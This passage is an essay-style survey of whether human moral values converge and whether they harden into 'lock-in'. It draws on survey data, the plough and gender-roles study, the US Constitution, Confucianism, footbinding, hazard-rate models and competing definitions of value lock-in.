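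It is also easy to select only the changes that look like progress. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and the philosopher Fin Moorhouse point out that modern people got their standards from the same history they are judging, so they naturally approve of where it led. They add that some changes look like steps backwards on certain moral views. There were no factory farms in 1900, but by 2025 farmers were killing more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year. To a total utilitarian, who thinks it good to add happy lives, smaller families may have been an enormous loss. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people. Few people outside philosophy would call smaller families a moral failure, but factory farming is harder for Huemer to dismiss, since he is a critic of the meat industry.

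MacAskill and Moorhouse also think past progress depended on victims advocating for themselves, which may not work for the remaining problems. Many of the groups who gained rights had protested, gone on strike and argued for their own cause. Chickens and people who do not yet exist can't do this. The most impressive part of the liberal trend may therefore come from problems that the victims could help to solve.

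### Have national values become more alike?

Huemer's trend spans centuries, and no opinion surveys go back that far. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) studied recent decades in *Worldwide Divergence of Values*, using answers collected from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They chose 40 questions about values that the World Values Survey had asked in all seven of its waves. For each question, they calculated the average answer in every country and measured how far apart these averages were. If countries were converging, this spread should have shrunk over time.

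The spread of opinion grew for 27 of the 40 questions. The median correlation between time and spread was 0.28, and the overall trend was modest, with a standardised effect of 0.17. But the spread of opinion on whether homosexuality is justifiable rose by 141 percent from the first wave to the last. It rose by 94 percent for prostitution, 61 percent for euthanasia and 42 percent for whether children should learn obedience. Opinion diverged most on the questions most closely tied to Welzel's emancipative values.

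The scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that people find divorce or homosexuality more justifiable.

| Question | Country | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience is an important quality in children | Australia | 39% | 18% |
| | Pakistan | 32% | 49% |
| Divorce is justifiable | Australia | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| | Pakistan | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable | Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
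| | Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |

From roughly 2000 to 2020, income per person in both Canada and Hong Kong rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000, but the gap in opinion between them widened by half, from 0.20 to 0.30. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that growing wealth made Western countries more emancipative but didn't have the same effect in most others. In Europe, richer countries had more distinctive values, but wealth and distinctiveness were not significantly linked in Asia or Africa.

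They also checked whether the result came from new countries joining the survey. Among 33 countries with data from each of the last three decades, values were more distinctive in the 2000s and the 2010s than in the 1990s. The 2000s and the 2010s did not differ significantly, so most of the divergence seems to have happened by the 2000s.

These results count strongly against the idea that trade and foreign television are steadily making everyone's values the same. They count less against Inglehart and Welzel, because wealth was the strongest predictor of which countries had similar values, and people in Hong Kong became more tolerant of homosexuality, though more slowly than Canadians. If two countries follow the same path and one starts earlier, the gap between them widens before it closes. In an invented example, the leader goes from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.9 while the follower goes from 0.3 to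 0.45 to 0.8. The gap is 0.2, then 0.35, then 0.1, so a survey that stopped at the second date would show divergence.

Pakistan fits this pattern less well, because support for obedience in children rose there while it fell in Australia. Jackson and Medvedev also found that neighbouring countries were becoming more alike. The link between geographic closeness and similarity of values roughly doubled, from 0.16 to 0.35. Countries with similar religions also had similar values, even after accounting for wealth. The world may be converging on several regional moralities. Forty years is too short to tell whether these will last, since one change of generations takes about that long in Inglehart's theory.

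### The plough and the position of women

If old differences can survive industrialisation, values in some places should still reflect a way of life that people gave up long ago. The economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn looked for such a place in "On the Origins of Gender Roles" (2013), starting from a theory of the Danish economist Ester Boserup. Guiding a plough and controlling the animals takes upper-body strength, and ploughing is hard to combine with looking after small children. Where people ploughed, men did most of the field work and women worked at home, whereas women did much more of the farming where people used hoes or digging sticks. Boserup thought that these arrangements turned into beliefs about the proper place of women, and that the beliefs persisted after people stopped farming.

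To test this, Alesina and colleagues took descriptions of over a thousand traditional societies from the *Ethnographic Atlas* database. They matched these societies to the languages people speak today to estimate the share of each country's population whose ancestors used the plough. They then compared countries, allowing for income, climate, how suitable the land was for farming and how complex the traditional societies had been.

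In 2000, women's participation in paid work ranged from about 16 percent in Pakistan to about 90 percent in Burundi. In the study's main comparison, it was roughly 15 percentage points lower in countries whose people all had plough-using ancestors than in countries where nobody did. Women in the plough countries also owned or managed fewer firms. People there agreed more often that men should have priority when jobs are scarce, and that men make better political leaders.

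Societies that already kept women at home might have been quicker to adopt the plough, in which case the causation would run the other way. To test this, Alesina and colleagues used the fact that ploughing helps more with some crops than with others. Wheat, barley and rye need large areas of land prepared in a short time, while sorghum and millet do not. When they predicted plough use from which of these crops would grow well in a place, they found the same result, with a larger effect. They also studied the children of immigrants in the United States and Europe. Daughters of parents from plough-using countries were less likely to work than other immigrants' daughters who had grown up in the same country. Local laws and job markets can't easily explain that difference, which suggests that families pass the beliefs on.

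Morgan Kelly, an economist in Dublin, thinks that studies of this type produce impressive results too easily. His objection is a form of Galton's problem, since neighbouring countries resemble each other in many ways. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), he generated random numbers that varied smoothly across a map, so that nearby places had similar values. He then substituted these numbers for the historical cause in more than two dozen published studies of persistence. In most of them, the random numbers explained the modern outcome at least as well as the historical cause did. In a later paper he adjusted such studies for broad geographical trends, and the effects typically fell by more than half.

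The plough study looks vulnerable to this criticism. Traditional plough use forms one large block across most of Europe, North Africa and Asia, and is nearly absent from the pre-Columbian Americas and from sub-Saharan Africa outside Ethiopia. Anything else that differs between these regions will also correlate with plough use. The evidence on immigrants is better because it holds their present surroundings fixed, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, since the thousands of daughters it covers come from a limited number of countries in those same regions. The evidence that families pass on beliefs about women's work is quite good, but it is much less certain that those beliefs came from the plough.

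Even if the whole theory is right, it supports only part of MacAskill's case. It would mean that two equally rich countries can hold different values because of something that happened thousands of years ago, which counts against Morris, who expects values to follow the current source of energy. But the cause would be soil and crops, not a campaign to keep women at home, and anyone living on good wheat land would probably have adopted the plough sooner or later.

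### Agreement through conquest and imitation

Societies may agree because the strongest of them made the others agree. Forethought cites the Mormon Church, which treated polygamy as a religious duty until the United States government pressured it intensely. In 1890 the Church's president received a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Germany and Japan became democracies after losing a war, and conquerors have converted whole populations to their religion. In each case people first complied, and later generations sincerely held the new values.

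MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the modern liberal consensus may be one big wave of this kind. They argue that modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. They also consider two other explanations, that industrial economies favour liberal values and that countries conform in order to trade and avoid war. None of these three explanations gives much reason to expect further progress. The one based on industrial economies would stop applying if machines did all the work and human labour had no economic value.

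They may give convergence too much credit by accepting that the world's moral views are broadly converging on liberal democratic values. Jackson and Medvedev's results suggest the opposite, at least for personal freedom. Democracy is a better example for them because, as they note, most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which would have looked bizarre two hundred years ago. This pretence is evidence of pressure to conform, though it also suggests that rulers expect their subjects to find democracy attractive.

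Imitation is weak evidence of independent discovery, but what people imitate isn't necessarily arbitrary. Most countries, some of them under colonial rule, learned chemistry from a few places in Europe, but that doesn't make the periodic table a local custom. People who had learned chemistry could test it for themselves. If people first accept a moral view under pressure, but keep it after the pressure has gone and can say why, that counts somewhat in its favour, though they may have kept it just because they grew up with it.

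Ideas that arose separately are better evidence of convergence. MacAskill gave Patel an example when discussing the origins of effective altruism. The Mohists of ancient China argued for impartial concern for everyone and helped besieged cities defend themselves. The British utilitarians reached a similar view some two thousand years later, apparently without drawing on the Mohists. So people in very different societies can find the same moral argument persuasive. But Mohism died out as a school, and MacAskill cites these forerunners because their ideas failed to catch on, which suggests that an argument may arise repeatedly and still need luck to spread. He thinks effective altruism was contingent by decades at least.

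### Would people agree if they thought about it long enough?

History can't settle whether people would converge if they had unlimited time and no one forced them. MacAskill and Moorhouse take up this question in *Convergence and Compromise*, asking whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. They were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought even a global dictator would do so, which they think is unlikely.

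They argue that some of today's agreement is shallow. Nearly everyone favours health and wealth because these help with almost any aim. A person who thinks only pleasure matters and a person who thinks people should get what they want can both support curing malaria. With far more advanced technology, the two would disagree, because the first might want to create beings in a state of uniform bliss who want almost nothing. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a similar split between people who think a great future must be recognisably human and people who want successors radically different from us, though both groups want to prevent the obvious catastrophes.

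People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and more of it could produce more disagreement. Two walkers who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whatever directions they take, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles.

The rest of the argument depends on what morality is. If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, people might converge on believing them. But the truth might be strange and demanding, and people who learned it might not care. If believing it would automatically motivate them, they might prefer not to find out. If there are no such facts, the best a person can aim for is what they would want after ideal reflection, and different people would reflect in different ways. They would start from different intuitions and disagree about how much weight to give simplicity or how far to follow an argument. Even two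 classical utilitarians would converge only if they agreed on exactly which experiences are best.

This argument sets a very high standard. Forethought counts a future as "mostly great" only if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one, and MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that few possible futures do. Small disagreements can then be enough to prevent a mostly great future. Agreeing that slavery is wrong requires much less, and their argument doesn't show that separate societies would have failed to reach that agreement.

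They also don't conclude that the future will be bad. If even a minority came to hold the right view, its members could bargain with everyone else. For example, one group might take the Milky Way for a society that most people today would like and leave the other galaxies to the utilitarians. Threats could spoil such bargains, because someone who doesn't mind cruelty to animals could threaten it to extract concessions from someone who does. In 2022 MacAskill estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1 percent of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he now estimates 5 to 10 percent.

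Derek Parfit had already given what is probably the best reply for convergence. In *On What Matters* (2011), he claims that nearly everyone would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He attributes much present disagreement to false factual beliefs, self-interest, or borderline questions that may have no exact answer. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, Parfit thought that people had barely begun to reflect. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he noted that very few people had worked on ethics without religion, and saw this as a reason for hope.

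MacAskill believes that moral argument is a weak force, but over a long enough period a weak force would be enough to produce convergence, provided that it pulls everyone towards the same place. Suppose a person's views shift by one random unit at every step of reflection. After 10,000 steps, they will typically be about 100 units from where they started. If good arguments also pull the person 2 percent of the way towards one particular view at each step, their typical distance from that view will settle at 1/√(1 − 0.98²), or about 5 units, however long they go on.

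Parfit thinks people's moral views would converge if nothing distorted their judgement, because he believes there are moral truths. Without such truths, people might come to hold different views and never agree. His claim is hard to test, because whenever two thoughtful people still disagree, a defender can say that something is distorting the judgement of at least one of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that something about the world might lead people, aliens and AI systems to the same morality. For example, having a good experience might incline anyone to believe that it is good. They find this more plausible than the common view that human beings would agree with one another but not with anyone else, since shared human preferences seem too vague to settle the details.

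Parfit's convergence is about beliefs, which may do little to change behavior. Christopher Brown, for example, has said that he eats meat even though he thinks doing so is indefensible. If everyone agreed with him, people might still go on eating meat for centuries. But campaigners would have an easier time, as the London committee did because Britain was already uneasy about slavery.

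## Do values start out changeable and then harden?

How easily campaigners can change a norm may also depend on its age. MacAskill thinks that values and institutions usually go through an early period when people can shape them, then harden, so a small effort at the start can achieve more than a large one later. His main examples are the US Constitution and the rise of Confucianism in China.

### A version that could turn out false

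A norm's hazard rate is the chance that people overturn it in the next period, given that it has survived until now. In the hardening model, this rate falls as the norm ages because the people who hold it keep making it harder to replace.

With a constant hazard, even a low one, a norm's chance of surviving shrinks towards zero over time. If the hazard instead starts at 30 percent per decade and halves every decade, the chance of survival is 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.925 and so on. This never drops below about 51 percent, so about half of such norms would last forever. A slower fall in the hazard might not let any norms last forever. If the hazard is 1/2 in the first decade, 1/3 in the second and 1/4 in the third, and so on, the chance of surviving n decades is 1/(n + 1), which still shrinks towards zero.

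The model is wrong if 500-year-old norms are abandoned about as often as 50-year-old ones. It is also wrong if old norms are abandoned less often for a reason other than entrenchment, such as nobody attacking them any more. Schliesser complains that MacAskill never says how to measure how plastic a society is. The share of serious attempts at change that succeed would be a reasonable measure, but historians can rarely count the attempts.

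### Has the American Constitution hardened?

The Constitution is an exception, because Congress keeps a record of proposed amendments. Only 27 of roughly 12,000 proposals have succeeded. Americans amended the Constitution eleven times in its first six years but only once in the last fifty. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, an essay in the California Law Review, divides the Constitution's history into three equal parts and counts fifteen amendments in the first, seven in the second and five in the third.

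Many of the early amendments settled matters left over from the debate over ratifying the Constitution. The states ratified the first ten together in 1791 as the Bill of Rights, which many critics had demanded when they agreed to accept the Constitution. If one counts the Bill of Rights as a single change, the three totals become six, seven and five, and the trend almost disappears. The easiest amendments also tend to come first, and once one has guaranteed a right such as free speech, it doesn't need to be passed again.

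Later amendments came in bursts. After 1804 there were none for sixty-one years, then three between 1865 and 1870, none for the next forty-three years, and four between 1913 and 1920. By then some observers worried that the Constitution had become too easy to change, and members of Congress tried and failed to make Article V's amendment procedure stricter. The rules are the same today. Someone looking at the record in 1860 would probably have concluded that the Constitution had hardened, but it was amended five years later. The historian Jill Lepore, in *Constitution was made to be amended. So what’s stopping us?*, dates the last meaningful amendment to 1971, so the present gap is still a little shorter than the one that ended in 1865.

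Some causes of today's difficulty in amending the Constitution grow with age. James Madison hoped that Americans would come to revere the Constitution, and those who revere it most are less willing to support any amendment. After long disuse, people also come to believe that amendment is impossible and stop trying. The growth in the number of states has made amendment harder too, but this has little to do with entrenchment. The legal scholar Rosalind Dixon has calculated that requiring about 62 percent of today's states, or 31, would be as demanding as requiring three-quarters of the original thirteen. Article V requires 38. Hostility between the parties also matters a great deal, and it has risen and fallen several times.

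State constitutions allow a better test, because there are fifty of them and they differ widely in age. The states have adopted 144 constitutions since 1776, about three each, and have ratified nearly 7,000 of the more than 10,000 amendments formally proposed. *The Philosophy of Amendment* argues that states have often changed their constitutions most when Americans were hardly amending the federal one. This suggests that people who want constitutional change pursue it where it is easiest to get.

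State constitutions have also hardened somewhat, since no state has held a constitutional convention since 1986. But the Massachusetts constitution dates from 1780 and Alaska's took effect in 1959, so age can hardly explain why both states stopped holding conventions. Something about recent American politics is a more likely cause.

The list of amendments is a poor record of American values. According to Lepore, constitutional change has long alternated between formal amendment and reinterpretation by the Supreme Court. The Court ended legal segregation in schools in 1954 without any change to the text. Since about 1968, she says, people who want constitutional change have mostly tried to influence who sits on the Court and how the justices read the document. The electoral college and the equal representation of states in the Senate are very hard to change, but they are rules about who holds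 power, so their persistence doesn't show that Americans' moral views have become equally hard to change.

### Confucianism after the Han

A Happier World, a YouTube channel that made a series of videos based on MacAskill's book, gives a short, simple account of the history of Confucianism. A period of rival schools ended in 221 BC, when the state of Qin conquered the rest of China. The Qin rulers favoured Legalism, a doctrine of harsh punishment and a strong state, and suppressed its competitors. After their dynasty collapsed fifteen years later, Confucianism became the popular ideology, and in this account every later dynasty embraced it until 1912.

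The details fit the hardening model less well. The early Han emperors did not favour Confucianism, which gained official status only under Emperor Wu, in the second century BC. After the Han dynasty fell in AD 220, China was divided for most of the next 370 years. Buddhism spread widely, and several rulers became devout Buddhists. In 819, more than nine hundred years after Emperor Wu's decision, the Confucian official Han Yu protested when the emperor honoured a relic of the Buddha. The emperor nearly had him executed, but banished him to the far south instead.

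MacAskill says only that Chinese culture had become more rigid by the Song dynasty (960–1279). Even then, the court suppressed the teachings of Zhu Xi for several years in the 1190s. Zhu Xi was a philosopher who had rebuilt Confucianism partly in answer to Buddhism. A later dynasty based the examinations for government office on his commentaries, which kept that role from the early fourteenth century until 1905. So Confucianism took well over a thousand years to reach its most secure period, and its content had changed a good deal by then.

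Those last six centuries are MacAskill's best evidence. Ambitious families had to teach their sons the approved texts, the sons who passed the examinations ran the state, and these officials had good reason to keep the system. The system survived two changes of dynasty, including a conquest by the Manchus. But it depended on the examinations. The government abolished them in 1905, the dynasty fell in 1912, and within a few years young intellectuals were blaming Confucius for China's weakness. Mao's government later campaigned against him, and the current government has encouraged a revival of Confucianism.

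Whether values seem to start out changeable also depends on the period one starts from. The rival Chinese schools arose only as the older order of the Zhou kings broke down, and Confucius himself said that he was handing on its traditions. Values had apparently been fairly settled, then became changeable, and then settled again.

Schliesser offers a different explanation. He points out that the age of the rival schools was also the Warring States period, and he thinks the absence of an empire helped many schools flourish, as it did in Renaissance Italy. If so, Chinese thought should have opened up again whenever the empire broke apart, however old Confucianism was by then. The spread of Buddhism after the fall of the Han fits this well. If he is right, values change more easily when power is divided than when one government can impose its own, and their age matters much less.

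### Law, persecution, schooling and conquest

People have often tried to make their values permanent by writing them into law. The drafters of the American Constitution made one clause on slavery unamendable until 1808. The clause prevented Congress from banning slave imports before then, and Congress banned them from the first day it could. The Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina, which John Locke helped write in 1669, were supposed to remain "sacred and unalterable" forever, but the colony's owners revised them the next year, and the colonists never fully accepted them.

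Persecution can be more effective if it is thorough enough. The Cathars, a Christian movement in southern France, rejected the Catholic priesthood and believed that an evil power had made the material world. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against them in 1209. The war lasted twenty years, and inquisitors then hunted the survivors for most of a century. They burned the last known Cathar holy man in the region in 1321. Nobody revived the movement on any scale, so the Church had permanently removed a rival.

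England's official religion is better evidence of hardening than the American amendments, because the same question kept coming up and the answer changed less and less often. Henry VIII broke with Rome in 1534. The first Act of Uniformity imposed a Protestant prayer book on every parish in 1549, Mary I restored Catholicism a few years later, and a new Act in 1559 brought back the prayer book and fined people who stayed away from church. The official religion changed direction four times in those 25 years. It changed only twice over the next century, when Parliament banned the prayer book in 1645 and when the restored monarchy brought it back. The Church of England has remained established ever since.

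People meant to entrench religious uniformity, though, and they failed. By the time the Act of 1662 had taken effect, about 2,000 ministers had lost their posts for refusing to conform, and the authorities imprisoned thousands of Quakers. The Dissenters survived, and from 1689 most of them could worship legally. A century later they formed the core of the movement against slavery. If the persecution had worked as well as the one in southern France, Britain might have had no Quakers to begin the campaign.

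Teaching children is a gentler method, but its effects may fade once the teaching stops. In "Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)" (2007), the economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln compared East and West Germans after reunification. East Germans, whose schools and newspapers had been under communist control for forty years, were much more likely to think that the state should provide for them. The gap was already closing, and the economists estimated that it would disappear in one or two generations.

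Schliesser observes that conquest accounts for most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting values. Conquest can spread the winners' values over a whole continent and remove the neighbours who might have challenged them. The losers' values change suddenly, often long after they were established. Spanish soldiers and priests destroyed the public religion of the Aztecs within a generation, despite its age. A value system that is secure against critics at home can still have a high hazard rate if its neighbours are stronger.

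Survival also doesn't guarantee that an institution keeps its values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson notes that firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely but often change their values greatly. The Church of England now ordains women and no longer fines people for missing services.

### Old norms that fell quickly

Figueroa and Fouka mention that Chinese parents bound their daughters' feet for nearly a thousand years, and that the custom then disappeared in less than a hundred. The political scientist Gerry Mackie, whose 1996 study they cite, reports that about 99 percent of girls in one rural county south of Beijing had bound feet in 1889, 94 percent in 1899 and none in 1919.

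Mackie thinks footbinding could collapse so fast because it was a convention about marriage. Parents who disliked it still bound their daughters' feet, since few families would accept a bride with natural feet. Suppose parents will stop once 20 percent of families would accept such a bride. Persuading 10 percent would then produce no visible change, but persuading 20 percent may lead all parents to stop. Reformers therefore founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

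In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), the anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates give a more economic explanation. They argue that binding kept young girls sitting at home, where they spun and wove by hand, and that it lost its purpose when factory cloth replaced their work. Either way, the norm was easier to change when it was older. China's Manchu rulers tried to ban footbinding in the 1660s and gave up after a few years, but about 240 years later, much weaker governments and private associations succeeded.

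Attitudes to same-sex relations in the United States changed even faster. Figueroa and Fouka report that the share of Americans who approved rose from 20 percent in 1990 to 60 percent in 2020. Their figures come from a study published in 2019, so the second date must be approximate. Disapproval had been the norm for centuries. English law punished sex between men by death from 1533, and the American colonies had similar laws. *What We Owe the Future* itself notes that only eleven years passed between the first legal same-sex marriages in an American state, in 2004, and the Supreme Court decision that legalised them nationwide.

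Opponents of same-sex marriage had seen the change coming and tried to entrench the older view. By 2012 about thirty states had banned same-sex marriage in their constitutions. These bans delayed the change by a few years at most, because public opinion kept moving and the Supreme Court could overrule the states. A determined attempt to harden a norm may therefore be a sign that the norm is already losing support.

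Two dramatic collapses don't refute the model, because it allows old norms a small chance of collapsing. If that chance is 2 percent per decade, one in fifty old norms should fall each decade, and people will write about those. Testing the model properly would require a list of old norms drawn up in advance, including all those that nobody managed to change.

### Why surviving norms may look hardened

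MacAskill's own examples have the opposite problem, because he chose institutions that had lasted. Most written constitutions don't last long. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton put their typical lifespan at about nineteen years in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). We can't learn much about how constitutions in general behave from how the American one became so durable.

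There is a subtler difficulty even with a complete list. Norms differ in how robust they are from the start, and the fragile ones disappear first. The average hazard among the survivors then falls, although nothing has happened to any of them. In an invented example, half of a thousand norms face a 10 percent hazard per decade and half face 50 percent, and these rates never change:

| Decades passed | Robust norms left | Fragile norms left | Average hazard in the next decade |
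|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 30% |
| 1 | 450 | 250 | 24% |
| 2 | 405 | 125 | 19% |
| 3 | 365 | 63 | 16% |
| 4 | 328 | 31 | 13% |
| 5 | 295 | 16 | 12% |

After fifty years the average hazard has dropped from 30 to about 12 percent. A historian who knew only the ages of these norms and when they fell would see the pattern MacAskill describes, even though no individual norm has become harder to overturn.

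Whether norms harden with age or the lasting ones were robust from the start hardly matters for predicting which norms will last, since older norms are more likely to last in both cases. But it matters a great deal to reformers. A reformer who waits fifty years will face a harder task if norms harden, but not if the robust ones were always robust. In that case, the only harm from waiting is what the norm does in the meantime.

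One way to separate the two explanations is to follow a single norm through repeated challenges of similar strength. England's official religion is about the closest case, and it seems to have become harder to change, though footbinding became easier to change. Another way is to compare young and old norms that were equally robust when they began, but that requires measuring their initial robustness, and nobody seems to have done this for moral norms. Hardening therefore seems to happen to particular institutions when a strong state or church keeps working to entrench them. There is little evidence that values generally harden with age.

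### Is the present an unusually plastic time?

MacAskill calls the present the global equivalent of China's age of rival schools. Schliesser replies that MacAskill's book also describes modern culture as homogeneous and refers to a single global culture. Jackson and Medvedev found that national values have moved further apart since 1981, which gives MacAskill some support. The rapid change in American attitudes to homosexuality also supports him, but less than it may seem, because modern campaigners have mass media, money and legal organisations that earlier ones lacked. Values may be changing faster only because the campaigns to change them are stronger.

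Even if values are unusually changeable today, influencing them now matters for the very long run only if they later harden. Parfit thought that people were living at the "hinge of history", when humanity's choices over the next few centuries would matter more than any others. Two years before his book, MacAskill (2020) argued in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that this was quite unlikely.

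He measures how influential a time is by how much expected good a person can do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing them for later. He then tests the claim that people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. He reasons that, before looking at any evidence, people should treat their place in history as random. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in a hundred million. Raising that second chance to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For comparison, a barely significant result from a well-run medical trial gives a factor of about three.

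MacAskill also thinks people easily overrate the importance of their own time. He quotes Li Si, the adviser who urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si helped found an empire that later dynasties rebuilt, but his own dynasty and its official doctrine did not last long.

A second argument is historical. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches, knew nothing of most threats to humanity and thought slavery natural. MacAskill thinks such a person would have done better to pass resources on to us than to spend them. Because knowledge should keep growing, people in later centuries will probably be more influential than we are. He allows in a footnote that people in 1600 may have been able to shape values for a very long time through religious institutions. This is a large exception when asking whether values harden, since the founders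 of England's church settlement had that opportunity.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill assumes too much by building a vast future into the claim. Parfit called the present a hinge largely because humanity might not survive it. Let N be the number of present and future people, in millions. If N is uncertain, the starting probability of being among the million most influential people is the average of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last. That possibility alone adds 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000, to the probability. This is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

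Mogensen's mathematics is right, but it supports claims about value lock-in less than claims about extinction. The high probability comes from futures in which hardly anyone lives after us, where it is easy to be among the most influential people. In a future where one set of values lasts for a million years, a great many people live after us, and the starting probability is as tiny as MacAskill said. Someone who believes that this century will fix those values therefore still needs strong evidence. If values did generally harden with age, that would be some of that evidence, because it would explain why people who live early have more influence.

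Mogensen also questions where MacAskill draws the line between direct spending and investment. MacAskill counts efforts to increase the number of impartial altruists, who care about everyone's good equally, as investment. But when he considers religious institutions, he seems to treat shaping values as direct spending. Together, these classifications imply that persuading people to abolish judicial torture would make a time more influential, while persuading them to care about everyone equally would not. Mogensen doubts that any clear principle supports this distinction. The ambiguity also affects the argument from the past, because much of what earlier people could achieve was shaping the goals of later generations.

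In the book, MacAskill sounds far more confident than in the paper that the present is special, writing that this century may well decide which values govern the future. This doesn't strictly contradict the paper, which already accepted that rapid economic growth and everyone still living on one planet are good reasons to expect the most influential people to live within the next few thousand years. The paper denied only that there were strong reasons to think those people are alive now. If the plastic period has centuries left, reformers might do more good by saving money, training successors and leaving the decisions to people who know more, but if advanced AI could end it within decades, their successors may have no chance to act.

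## How permanent must values be to count as locked in?

How firmly values become fixed determines whether later reformers could still change them. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill defines value lock-in as an event that causes one or more value systems "to persist for an extremely long time". He doesn't specify how long that is or how likely the values must be to last that long. After a worldwide lock-in, he writes, some changes might still occur, but the broad moral outlines of society would be settled. Other writers use the term for anything from values that are hard to change to values that nobody could ever change.

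### Five meanings, from weak to strong

In the weakest sense, values are locked in when they have become harder to change. In a passage that Schliesser quotes, MacAskill writes that ideological change in Song China was "still possible" but "much more difficult than before". Schliesser takes this rigidity to be what MacAskill calls lock-in. Values lock in fairly often in this sense, and the lock-in can end, as it did for Confucianism after the government abolished the examinations in 1905.

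A more demanding meaning is that the values will probably last. MacAskill's own definition uses this meaning, as does *What is value lock-in?*, a video script by A Happier World. The script calls the popularity of Confucianism "a great example of value lock-in" just after mentioning that Mao's government suppressed it. This meaning requires more stability over longer periods. For values to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, the chance that someone overturns them must stay near 1 percent per century. For a million years, it must stay near one in 95,000 per century.

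Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has an even longer period in mind. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he uses lock-in to mean that things such as who holds power or which ideology dominates stay in place "indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years". In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson describes lock-in as the point when the values that control actions "stop changing", without giving a period. He doesn't think "forever" is at issue, because he expects any power that ruled Earth to face alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

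Lock-in can also mean that the long-run outcome has become much clearer. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman use this meaning in "AGI and Lock-in" (2022). In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill calls theirs the best definition he knows of.

MacAskill's essay also describes a firmer kind of lock-in, in which the people in power could change their views and alter society but never will. He regards such cases as central to the concept. An example would be a dictator who could call an election tomorrow but never wants to, and whom nobody can force to do so.

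In the strongest sense, values are locked in when they can't be changed. The entry *Value lock-in* on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, describes a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". The philosopher Toby Ord describes a slightly weaker condition in *The Precipice* (2020), where key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* mentions an early lock-in event that would prevent later generations from producing a mostly great future. Such an event would permanently rule out the best futures but could leave many different mediocre ones open.

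Confucianism in imperial China meets only the weaker standards:

| Meaning | Who uses it | Did Confucianism qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Change is costly | MacAskill's glass metaphor, Schliesser | Yes, at least from the Song dynasty |
| The values will probably last | MacAskill's 2022 definition, *What is value lock-in?*, Karnofsky, Hanson | For centuries, but not for a million years |
| Long-run uncertainty has fallen sharply | Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman; MacAskill in 2025 | Only about the next few centuries |
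| Rulers could change the values but never will | MacAskill's central cases in 2025 | No, since several rulers turned to Buddhism |
| Change is impossible | EA Forum; Ord comes close | No |

The order is approximate. Uncertainty about the long run can fall a good deal even if every value people hold today is about to change.

### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

The definition by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman applies to any feature of the world, such as a law, a religion or a form of government. As MacAskill quotes it, a feature locks in at a certain time if:

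- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and
- after that time, the uncertainty is significantly lower, and a much smaller set of possibilities has more than a trivial probability.

They define *global value lock-in* more narrowly. Before it, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. After it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values outside that set.

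Suppose a world government passes a law that nobody will ever repeal. It requires a computer to choose one of two religions by lot in a thousand years and impose it on everyone. Nobody's religion has changed yet, but only two outcomes are left, so the world's long-run religion has locked in under the general definition. This isn't yet global value lock-in, because the people in power still hold many different beliefs.

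How well the definition works depends on whose uncertainty it uses. If a historian discovered tomorrow that the world's values had been heading for a single outcome since 1800, our uncertainty would fall sharply, but the discovery wouldn't be what fixed those values. The definition makes more sense if it uses the uncertainty of an observer who knows everything about the world at the time. Even then, people can disagree about how much uncertainty is "notable".

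Lock-in may also begin before anyone has the means to make values last. The same Forethought essay describes a hypothetical world government that will very probably stay in power for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, then uses those twenty to secure the next forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such periods would cover more than a million years, but the government would have to succeed in every one. If its chance of success in each period were 90 percent, its chance of getting through all seventeen would be about 17 percent. At 99 percent, it would be about 84 percent. So early control makes lock-in probable only if success in each period is close to certain.

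### Persistent path-dependence

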